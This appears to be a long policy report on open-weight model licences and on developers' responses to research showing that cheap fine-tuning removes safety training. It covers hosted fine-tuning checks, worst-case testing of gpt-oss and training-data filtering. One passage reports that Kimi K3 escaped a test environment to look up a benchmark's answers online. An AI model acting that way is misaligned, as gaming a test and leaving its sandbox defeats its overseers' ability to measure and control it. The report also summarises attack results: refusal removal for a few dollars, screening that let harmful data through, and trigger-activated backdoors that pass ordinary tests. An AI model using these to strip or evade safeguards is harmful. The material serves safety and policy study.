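Other developers quickly adopted parts of the approach. In August 2023, Alibaba released Qwen-7B under a licence that similarly barred using it to improve other models and required a separate licence for commercial use above 100 million users. Google attached a list of prohibited uses to its Gemma models in February 2024. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released its early models under a licence with RAIL-style restrictions, including a ban on military use. If adoption by several developers is enough to make a norm, licences with use restrictions had become one within about two years of BLOOM's release, though no particular safety finding had prompted the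 change.

Meta relaxed the terms that protected it from competitors. The *Llama 3.2 Community License*, from September 2024, kept the 700-million-user limit and the acceptable use policy but no longer contained the ban on improving other models. Users could now train other models on Llama's outputs if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name, which also advertised Llama.

Other developers went further and dropped the safety terms too. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, and Alibaba published Qwen3 that April under Apache 2.0. Both are standard software licences with no list of forbidden uses. Foster describes the terms of these two models as close to open source and links the spread of openness to intense competition for technological leadership. Competition explains the change better than any new evidence about safety does. A business choosing between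 two equally good models has a reason to prefer the one with fewer legal conditions, so each permissive release puts developers with restrictive licences at a greater disadvantage.

Apertus 1.5, a model from Swiss public research institutions, uses a newer arrangement that combines an open-source licence with gated downloads (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*). Its weights are under Apache 2.0, but people must accept an acceptable use policy before downloading them from the official page. Apache 2.0 lets them pass copies on without that policy, so the gate cannot control who ends up with the model. It does let the developers contact people who download through it, and they plan to use it to send those people updates.

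## How developers responded when fine-tuning was shown to remove safety training

Meta relied on a licence it could hardly enforce against strangers and on months of safety training to protect Llama 2. In October and November 2023, three papers showed that anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove most of its safety training at little cost. This mattered to Meta, which gave its weights away, and to OpenAI, which had just begun letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. OpenAI tightened its checks within weeks. Meta kept publishing weights and does not appear to have publicly tied any release decision to these findings.

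### What the researchers found

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used fine-tuning to remove most refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers fine-tune on OpenAI's servers, and from the smallest Llama 2 chat model. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo cost them less than 20 cents. Both models then complied with many kinds of harmful request that the researchers had not trained them on.

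Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals too, though less. After fine-tuning on one popular harmless dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the worst harm rating to about 32% of the test requests. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that turns a model into a tutor for high-school students and trusts the original safety training. The tutor might answer requests that the original model would have refused, and the company might not notice.

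The same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they had cut the refusal rate of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model to about 1% for less than $200. The original had refused 95% of the requests in one of their tests. In November, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* that they had found the same weakness in GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model and available only through hosted access. The fine-tuned version gave harmful answers to 95% of 59 test requests, compared with 7% for the original.

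By July 2024 the cost of removing safety training from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had fallen to less than $2.50, according to *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024). The drop from $200 partly reflects a difference in what was counted. Lermen and colleagues included the cost of preparing their training data, while Volkov already had such data and included only the cost of renting a computer. A fraudster could easily afford either amount.

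All four papers report that the altered models kept their general abilities. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, for example, scored 62% on a broad test of knowledge before the change and 63% after. But the safety tests mostly measured whether a model tried to answer, not whether its answer was correct or useful. Volkov points out that a model could score highly on such a test while writing gibberish. Qi and colleagues call their assessment of harm "somewhat conceptual" because it did not weigh how much damage each answer could do.

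### Why safety training is shallow

During its original training on text, a model learns facts and skills that people can misuse. Safety training is brief by comparison and leaves most of them in place.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) explains the weakness by how a model writes. It produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the request and on the tokens already written. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

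P(answer | request) = P(t₁ | request) × P(t₂ | request, t₁) × P(t₃ | request, t₁, t₂) × …

Safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens in a response. It makes an apology the likely opening, and a refusal follows because text that opens with an apology usually continues that way. The probabilities of later tokens stay close to what they were before, so a small amount of further training can restore the old behaviour by shifting the opening back. This explanation has some experimental support, since extending safety training beyond the first few tokens often made models more resistant to common attacks.

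*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) examined how safety training changes a model's internal computation. At each layer, the model represents its input as a list of numbers, *x*, and multiplies it by a table of weights, *W*. The inputs for which *Wx* = 0, meaning that the layer passes nothing on, form the null space of *W*. Jain and colleagues found that safety training changes the weights only slightly, in a way that pushes unsafe requests towards this null space and leaves safe requests mostly alone. The model keeps the ability to carry out unsafe requests but diverts those it recognises as unsafe. Most of the experiments used small models trained on an artificial language, but the researchers ran similar tests on Llama 2 and Llama 3.

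Later reviews broadly agree. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes safety training as a "wrapper" around abilities that the model still has. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds a theoretical result that if safety training has moved a model slightly away from its original training, further training tends to move it back.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens safety training. The first is that a network often forgets earlier training when it learns something new, and refusal is part of that earlier training. The second is that the aims of being helpful and being harmless conflict, so training only on examples where the model does what the user asks will make it more willing to comply in general.

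*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) states that no known method can definitively prevent people from training open weights for harmful purposes. It instead studies ways to slow such training, so that misusers need more steps and money.

### What OpenAI changed in hosted fine-tuning

OpenAI had foreseen the problem when it opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023. It said it would screen customers' training data with its general moderation tool and a second system built on GPT-4, and that the aim was to preserve the original model's safety features.

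OpenAI therefore learned more from the findings about its screening than about the danger. The screening let through all 100 openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted. The researchers' own GPT-4-based grader flagged every one, so a stricter filter was technically possible. They suspected that OpenAI had set its filter to raise few alarms. This would make commercial sense, because every false alarm blocks a paying customer's job, but it would be the opposite of what OpenAI had done with its GPT-3 filter in 2021.

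Qi and colleagues published their results in October, less than two months after fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo became available, and told OpenAI about them beforehand. Zhan and colleagues, who were red-teaming GPT-4's fine-tuning with OpenAI before its public release, also reported their results to the company before publishing them in November. When they repeated their method, OpenAI was filtering out some harmful prompts. OpenAI had therefore responded within about a month of the October paper and before the November paper appeared. Private warning explains much of this speed, since OpenAI could start work before the public knew of the problem.

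The new filter fixed only part of the problem. The examples that Zhan and colleagues had used still passed it. In December 2023, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* reported that the filter blocked openly harmful data for GPT-4, but that harmless data still weakened the model's refusals. Better screening can't prevent this, because the data contains nothing harmful.

Qi and colleagues had discussed two further defences. A provider could add safety examples to every customer's data. In their test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, this cut the share of worst-rated answers from 92% to 23%, still well above the original model's 2%. A provider could also test the fine-tuned model and refuse to deploy it if it failed. OpenAI adopted this second defence.

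| Date | Who could start new fine-tuning | Safety checks |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Developers, on GPT-3.5 Turbo | Screening of training data |
| November 2023 | Selected testers, on GPT-4 | Screening, with new filters for harmful prompts |
| August 2024 | All developers on paid plans, on GPT-4o | Repeated automated tests of finished models, and monitoring of use |
| May 2026 | Only organisations that had fine-tuned before | Tests in 13 categories, with a block on models that fail |
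| July 2026 | Only those that had used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days | The same |
| From 6 January 2027 | Nobody | None needed for new training |

By August 2024, ten months after Qi and colleagues proposed the tests on finished models, OpenAI had begun running them (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, 2024). OpenAI did not cite the research, but it seems the most likely cause, since the tests cost money and can only turn customers away. A wish to avoid embarrassment could also explain the tests, because any harmful answer would come from OpenAI's own servers, but that worry would have been stronger after researchers showed how easily this could happen. The findings did not lead OpenAI to restrict the service. It offered fine-tuning to more customers and on a better model, and relied on the added checks to make this safe.

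According to *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide for customers in 2026, the company tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, such as hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. Each category has a pass mark. If too many answers fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories were responsible. These tests catch accidental damage from harmless data, which screening the data could not do. They work less well against a determined attacker, who can train a model to behave well under ordinary tests and misbehave when a user gives it a secret signal, as Qi and colleagues had shown.

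Researchers were still working on that gap in October 2025. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) tested eight strong attacks that basic data screening did not detect. It proposed an AI auditor that examines the data together with the model before and after training and gives the fine-tuning job a risk score. The auditor could detect harmful fine-tuning before anyone used the model.

Other providers have similar rules. On its Azure cloud service, Microsoft rejects training data that contains too much harmful content, and it tests the finished model before a customer can use it. This is weak evidence of a norm, because Microsoft is OpenAI's partner and sells its models. Microsoft's instructions are also undated, so they don't show how long it took to adopt these checks.

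### The end of self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI's largest restriction on fine-tuning probably had little to do with these findings. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to organisations that had never used it, and it will accept no new training jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027. OpenAI told developers by email that its newer models followed instructions so well that a carefully written prompt was cheaper and faster, and that fewer customers needed fine-tuning (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*).

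OpenAI gives no safety reason in the quoted part of the email. It might have had one and left it out, but the commercial explanation is believable. According to Sawers, Google still offered fine-tuning of its hosted models, and Anthropic offered it through Amazon. If the findings had made hosted fine-tuning too dangerous to sell, these competitors would have had the same reason to stop. The closure also came 31 months after the paper by Qi and colleagues, and OpenAI had spent much of that time expanding the service.

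The closure does show how much control a host keeps over its models, whereas Meta cannot disable copies of Llama 2 that others have downloaded. Fine-tuned models stop working when OpenAI retires the model they are based on, and it plans to retire the main versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. That will disable every fine-tuned copy of those versions, including any whose safety training someone has secretly removed.

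In January 2024, Qi and his co-authors summarised their work for lawmakers in Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*. They argued that hosted fine-tuning brings the risk of a closed model close to that of an open one, so policymakers should focus less on whether a model is open or closed and more on how people use it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, reply that a provider can detect an attack on its fine-tuning service and revoke the resulting model, whereas nobody can do either with open weights.

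OpenAI's record supports Toh and Jain on revocation, but they overstate the case for detection. OpenAI's screening caught none of the 100 harmful examples in 2023, and researchers could still get past basic screening in 2025. Stanford HAI described the defences accurately when it wrote, but the two kinds of access have since become less alike because OpenAI could improve its checks every few months.

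### What Meta did with its weights

Qi and colleagues name only OpenAI among the organisations they warned. They also thank a member of Meta's generative AI group for comments on their draft, so at least one person at Meta knew of the results before publication. A formal warning would have helped Meta little, because the company could apply the lesson only to its next model.

In the Llama 2 paper, published three months before the findings, Touvron and colleagues stated Meta's position that open release, "when done safely", would benefit society. They asked developers to do their own safety testing and tuning before building products on the chat models. Lermen and colleagues object that the paper describes Meta's safety training and red-teaming in detail but never discusses people who fine-tune a model to misuse it. This was a real gap, but Meta was not ignoring the findings, which had not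 yet been published.

The findings also changed less for Llama 2 than the headline numbers suggest, because misusers could already download the base models. Lermen and colleagues showed that misusers could also take the chat model and remove only its refusals, keeping all of Meta's work on following instructions. The findings did more to weaken the argument that months of safety training make it safe to release a model's weights.

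Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, six months after the first papers, again with downloadable weights. According to Volkov, someone published a high-quality version of the 70-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed within 20 days. People who wanted such a model no longer had to fine-tune it themselves. Volkov's paper came out on 1 July, and Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July. Its largest version had 405 billion parameters, nearly six times as many as the largest Llama 2 model.

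*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a wider range of safety work than the Llama 2 paper. Meta began this work in pretraining, continued it with safety fine-tuning and red-teaming, and assessed what it calls "uplift" for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. Uplift is the risk a model adds beyond existing technology such as web search, so it is a form of marginal risk. Meta also offered classifiers, programs that developers can add to check a model's inputs and outputs.

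These measures differ greatly in how well they hold up against fine-tuning. Someone who wants harmful answers can leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals. A finding of low uplift holds up better, because fine-tuning that only removes refusals cannot reveal knowledge the model never had. But the test for uplift must use a version of the model that does not refuse, since a refusal may otherwise look like ignorance. Meta's attention to uplift is therefore the part of its work that best fits the findings about fine-tuning. It is weak evidence that those findings influenced Meta, though, because the company may instead have followed the studies of uplift for biological attacks that OpenAI and the research institute RAND published early in 2024.

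Zuckerberg made a similar argument in an open letter that accompanied Llama 3.1. He thought the first question should be whether a model could help people do more harm than they could with information quickly found through a search engine. If it can't, it doesn't matter much whether someone can remove its refusals. Meta could hold this position without disputing any result in the fine-tuning papers.

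Qi and colleagues had suggested strengthening the licences of open models by requiring anyone who publishes a fine-tuned version to run safety checks first, or to train it by a method that preserves refusals. They admitted that such terms would be hard to enforce against people who intend harm, but a required test could help a good deal when a careful business weakens a model by accident. They also thought it unclear who, if anyone, would be liable under existing law when a customer removes a safeguard and the altered model causes harm. Meta did not adopt compulsory checks, even in its April 2025 licence for Llama 4.

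The first sign of a change came on 30 July 2025, when Zuckerberg published a letter on "personal superintelligence". He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced. On a call with investors the same day, he said that Meta had never published all of its models. He said that some had become so large that few outsiders could use them, and that publishing these might mainly help competitors. He also mentioned safety concerns. In April 2026, Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first of its Muse models, through hosted access without publishing the weights.

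If the fine-tuning findings led Meta to keep Muse Spark closed, the company took 30 months to respond, but that link is doubtful. Zuckerberg spoke of future superintelligence, not of refusals that people can train away, and the commercial motives he gave explain the change at least as well. Meta's executives had already discussed investing less in Llama. The company had also published three generations of weights after the findings (Llama 3, 3.1 and 4), when its business case for openness was strong, and it became cautious when that case weakened. Safety concerns may have contributed to the decision but probably did not determine it.

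### Whether the findings mattered yet

Defenders of open release replied, with good reason, that a model without refusals can provide only what it has learned, and that the models of 2023 had not learned much that would help someone cause a catastrophe. Misusers also had alternatives, since most open-weight models, as Volkov notes, had no safety training at all. Removing Llama's refusals therefore added one more uncensored model to the many that already existed. In 2024, the US government's NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions on open weights.

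Lermen and colleagues concede much of this. In the 2024 revision of their paper, they describe the risk of misuse from the models then available as limited. But they answer that later models will probably be much more dangerous, particularly in hacking, biological weapons and the ability to operate and copy themselves without human help, and that such models might appear within a few years. Safety training would protect them no better than it did models in 2023. A developer used to publishing weights might release those of a dangerous model, and could not withdraw them after learning what the model could do.

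The two sides agree on the technical facts and largely agree about the models of 2023. They disagree about what a developer should do before models become dangerous. Toh and Jain would base the decision on capability. They accept that people will strip the safeguards from weaker open models, because the worst outcome is limited and the benefits of openness are large, but they would not publish the weights of the most capable systems. It is difficult to recognise when a model has become too capable to release openly.

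*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says advanced open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones. Developers of open models may therefore have less than a year to decide what to do after a closed model first shows a dangerous ability. The document also says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to examine the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning.

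In October 2023, Lermen and colleagues argued that every decision to release weights should take account of what fine-tuning could do to the model. A developer can remove the refusals itself and measure what the model can then do, rather than guess whether the model is too weak to be dangerous. OpenAI did so before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, 21 months after that recommendation.

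## Worst-case testing and data filtering before weights are published

In a worst-case fine-tuning test, a developer trains a copy of its own model to be harmful before release, to see what misusers could do with the weights. The developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a misuser who removes the model's refusals can get less dangerous information from it. OpenAI published a worst-case test of gpt-oss in August 2025, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published a case of data filtering with measured effects in October 2026. Few of their competitors are known to have published either.

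### The delays to gpt-oss

OpenAI twice postponed gpt-oss, the open model it had announced in spring 2025, and cited safety only the second time. It had planned to release the model in early summer, but on 10 June Sam Altman wrote on X that it would come later in the summer because the research team had made an unexpected advance that needed more time. On 11 July, about a week before the new launch date, he postponed it again, saying that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that it could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI published two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, 25 days after the second announcement.

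### How OpenAI trained its own model for harm

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI staff, describes the test. Earlier developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence of how an altered version would behave. Wallace and colleagues instead assumed an attacker with skilled staff and several million dollars' worth of computing time, who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further.

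The researchers acted as attackers, using OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. They first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it several sets of specialist questions. They also had o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them. They then compared the trained model with o3, which OpenAI offered only through hosted access, and with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3).

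| Biology test | What it asks for | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that papers rarely spell out | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of a biological attack | Worse | No clear difference |
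| TroubleshootingBench | Causes of failed experiments, from unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the Gryphon test because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human experts' 20%. The fine-tuned version still scored below the experts at finding errors in protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned version did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

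For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player proves a break-in by finding a hidden piece of text. The training made little difference. Removing refusals didn't help because the original model had never refused these tasks, and the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a good approach too early. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% without hints. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many tries, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

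### The decision rule

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), one question OpenAI considered for the release was whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. High is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published policy on which test results call for which safeguards. In biology, a model reaches it if it can give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in any of these areas.

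OpenAI's second question was whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI answered no, because on most of the tests at least one existing open-weight model already came close to gpt-oss. It did not ask the same question about cybersecurity.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open-weight models for harm, so they underestimated what attackers could get from those models and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. In this strict comparison, they found that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability.

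The comparison with o3 depends more on OpenAI's own judgment. In July 2025 OpenAI treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, but it had judged o3 to be below that level. A model weaker than o3 should also be below High if OpenAI judged o3 correctly. Outsiders could not check that judgment because OpenAI had not published the scores at which a model becomes High.

### What the outside reviewers could see

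METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, was one of several outside reviewers. OpenAI showed them a draft of the method and the results of trying it on another of its models, o4-mini. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and called six of them urgent. In its model card, OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR counts eight as fully implemented.

One urgent recommendation from the review led OpenAI to check ProtocolQA. The check showed that an earlier version had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. METR's advice also led OpenAI to use the protocols in which o3 had inserted errors.

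But OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether to publish the weights. METR also had to sign a nondisclosure agreement and submit its account of the review for approval. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

The most important gap is that nobody outside OpenAI can say how much higher gpt-oss would have had to score for the company to withhold the weights. METR asked for clear criteria for High capability, and OpenAI replied that it decided through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had registered thresholds for biology and chemistry internally in advance, but it did not disclose them.

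### Twenty-two months after the findings

In October 2023, researchers showed how cheaply fine-tuning removes refusals. OpenAI released gpt-oss 22 months later. That response lag overstates how slowly the company acted, because it published no language model's weights in between, so gpt-oss was the first release to which it could apply the finding.

The findings are also a convincing cause of the test. Wallace and colleagues cite research on removing refusals, including work from October 2023, to explain why they tested an altered model. A commercial motive for the test is hard to find, since it cost money and could only delay or block the release. OpenAI may have feared blame for a misused model, but the research had made that fear more reasonable. It is less clear whether the results decided the release, because Wallace and colleagues say only that the results contributed to it.

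### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of training

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned by filtering hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halving several biology datasets. To measure the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which performed about as well on general tests and had been trained on the full biology datasets. The two models also scored about the same on biology tests, so the halving had no visible effect. A likely reason is that the remaining half still contained most of the same facts.

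A stricter filter worked much better in an experiment published the same month. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), mainly from EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, tried to filter out nearly all text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data.

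The filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 scientific documents. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look, and they stayed in.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the rest and removed those it judged dangerous.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist flagged, about 8% of the main training data. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training.

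O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with the standard multiple-choice test, which covers harmless knowledge that is close to weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while random guessing should score 25%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored each answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options. In this second format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on tests of unrelated knowledge did not fall.

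O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the material left out of their training data. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text did not give the models the missing knowledge either, although it quickly weakened the other safeguards in the study.

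This is a large improvement, but 10,000 steps is not much of an obstacle in itself. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues expect that attackers would struggle mainly to find good training material. The dataset the researchers used contained only harmless substitutes for weapons knowledge, and making it, along with similar datasets and their tests, had cost more than $200,000. Nobody has yet established how much real material an attacker would need.

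### What filtering cannot stop

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary. Further training that disrupts a model's processing of harmful subjects made the supplied information harder to use, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the text. The added harm may be limited, since an attacker who can find the right paper can also read it, though a capable model could explain the paper to a beginner. The experiment did not measure how much that would help.

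Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. In other studies, researchers removed toxic text from the training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs precise facts, found in only a few documents, to give useful advice on a virus, but can learn to be abusive from almost any text.

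The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, and O'Brien and colleagues had not trained them to follow instructions. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. The experiment therefore gives developers a good reason to filter, but they cannot use it to predict how much protection they would get.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering on a far larger model, to address a different danger. It offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through hosted access on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3.

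During this further training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed both for the open release but kept the general programming tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code chosen by an attacker. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the results for the older model and a competing model.

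| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight competitor | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Further training would have raised the score by 57.2 points without data filtering and still raised it by 47.7 with it, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of the increase. One probable reason is that hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Another is that K3.1 Pro started from K3's weights, so filtering the later training data could not remove what K3 had already learned.

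The cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score below that of DeepSeek's model, which it would otherwise have beaten. This fits Moonshot's stated aim, quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot added that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open-weight models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review.

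Moonshot is not known to have tested whether fine-tuning would restore the lost 9.5 points. Training material for this is easier to find than material on biological weapons, since many hacking challenges are public. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on such challenges with little gain, but gpt-oss, unlike K3.1 Pro, lacked the general ability to carry out long tasks.

Several things could have led Moonshot to make the cuts. In August 2026 K3 had escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. British and American government testers, whose results NIST published, found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to attack software. China also proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware, but only about a week before the announcement, too late to have affected how Moonshot trained the model. The company may still have expected government pressure.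 Moonshot's own measurements remain the best-documented cause. The cuts removed a skill that some customers would have paid for.

### Whether this is a norm

In July 2025, just before gpt-oss was released, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues looked for published tests of open-weight models with their safeguards removed and found none from Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek (*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, 2025). Meta said it had assessed chemical, biological and nuclear risks but reported neither methods nor results. Alibaba had tested refusals only briefly, and DeepSeek had reported no safety tests.

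Dombrowski and colleagues also published free software for such tests. It multiplies a model's accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects by the share of harmful requests it complies with. A model that answers 70% of the questions correctly and complies with 5% of harmful requests scores 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 95%, the score becomes 0.665. The difference, 0.63, is the "safety gap", the danger that refusals were hiding. In the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, the gap grew with model size. A basic test of this kind is cheap, so cost cannot explain why large companies did not publish one.

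The situation in late 2026 is only slightly better. The table covers six leading developers that have published weights. The evidence on testing for Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek dates from July 2025.

| Developer | Published test with safeguards removed | Published data filtering |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for gpt-oss | Yes, with no visible effect from halving the biology data |
| Moonshot AI | None known | Yes, with a measured effect on hacking |
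| Z.AI | None known | None known |
| Meta | None found | Mentioned without details |
| Alibaba | None found | None known |
| DeepSeek | None found | None known |

Z.AI's position is the most mixed. In the framework it wrote with Concordia AI in November 2026, Tse and colleagues call worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step before an open-weight release and data filtering one of the strongest defences available. Z.AI had already published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, after holding them back for two weeks because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model card did report the increase in hacking ability. The score on one test of exploiting flaws rose from 24.4 for the previous version to 54.4.

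Reporting what a model can do is useful, but it does not test what an attacker could make of it. After the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, does not publish its models' weights and has an interest in the result. But a worst-case test by Z.AI would have assumed from the start that attackers could remove the safeguards.

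Neither worst-case testing nor measured filtering is a norm yet, therefore. Worst-case testing is a recommendation with one well-documented example, and measured filtering has little more support. The adoption lag for worst-case testing is at least 37 months, counted from October 2023 to November 2026. Some developers may run such tests privately, but it is hard for competitors to expect this of one another when nobody can see it being done.

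### Who chooses the baseline

OpenAI and Moonshot each chose their own tests, comparison models and standard for an acceptable result. Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with closed models on its own test, which outsiders could not repeat when it announced the model. Its rule also allows more dangerous open-weight models as closed models improve, with no fixed limit. Wallace and colleagues warned of a similar problem, in which a series of releases reaches a dangerous level although each one adds only a little risk.

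Tse and colleagues argue that the limit for open-weight models should be lower than for hosted ones, because the developer cannot monitor users or withdraw the model. OpenAI applied the same High level to both. It partly made up for this by applying the level to a version of gpt-oss that it had deliberately made more dangerous, but an attacker might still make the model more dangerous than OpenAI did.

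A developer also decides how much effort to put into a worst-case test. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly little data and simple tools, and that they did not put the filtered material back into training. Each of these limits could make the model look safer than it is. A low score therefore cannot prove that a model is safe, although a worst-case test can show that it is dangerous. The weights also stay available while attackers' methods improve, so a result from August 2025 may understate what someone could do with gpt-oss later.

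Worst-case testing requires choosing a baseline, and OpenAI and Moonshot at least published enough for others to criticise their choices. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers describe the attacker they have in mind, including the attacker's skills, money and time, before they run any tests. Medical researchers similarly commit to an analysis plan before a trial so that they cannot adjust it to suit the results. METR would like developers to apply the same discipline to their risk thresholds by publishing them, or at least showing them to outside reviewers before testing begins.

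## How much evidence is needed to restrict open weights

The findings about fine-tuning led OpenAI to test an altered copy of gpt-oss before releasing the original, while Meta went on to publish the weights of Llama 3 and Llama 4. Neither company is known to have disputed the findings. People who agree about a finding can still disagree about what to do, because the decision also depends on how bad the harm could be and what would be lost by restricting the weights.

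Suppose that a ban on publishing a certain kind of model would do society 1 unit of harm through lost research and competition, and would prevent a possible disaster. Someone who thinks the disaster would do 100 units of harm should support the ban once the probability of disaster exceeds 1%. Someone who expects 20 units of harm should wait until the probability exceeds 5%. If a new test leads both people to raise their estimate of the probability from 0.5% to 2%, the first can reasonably switch to supporting the ban while the second reasonably continues to wait.

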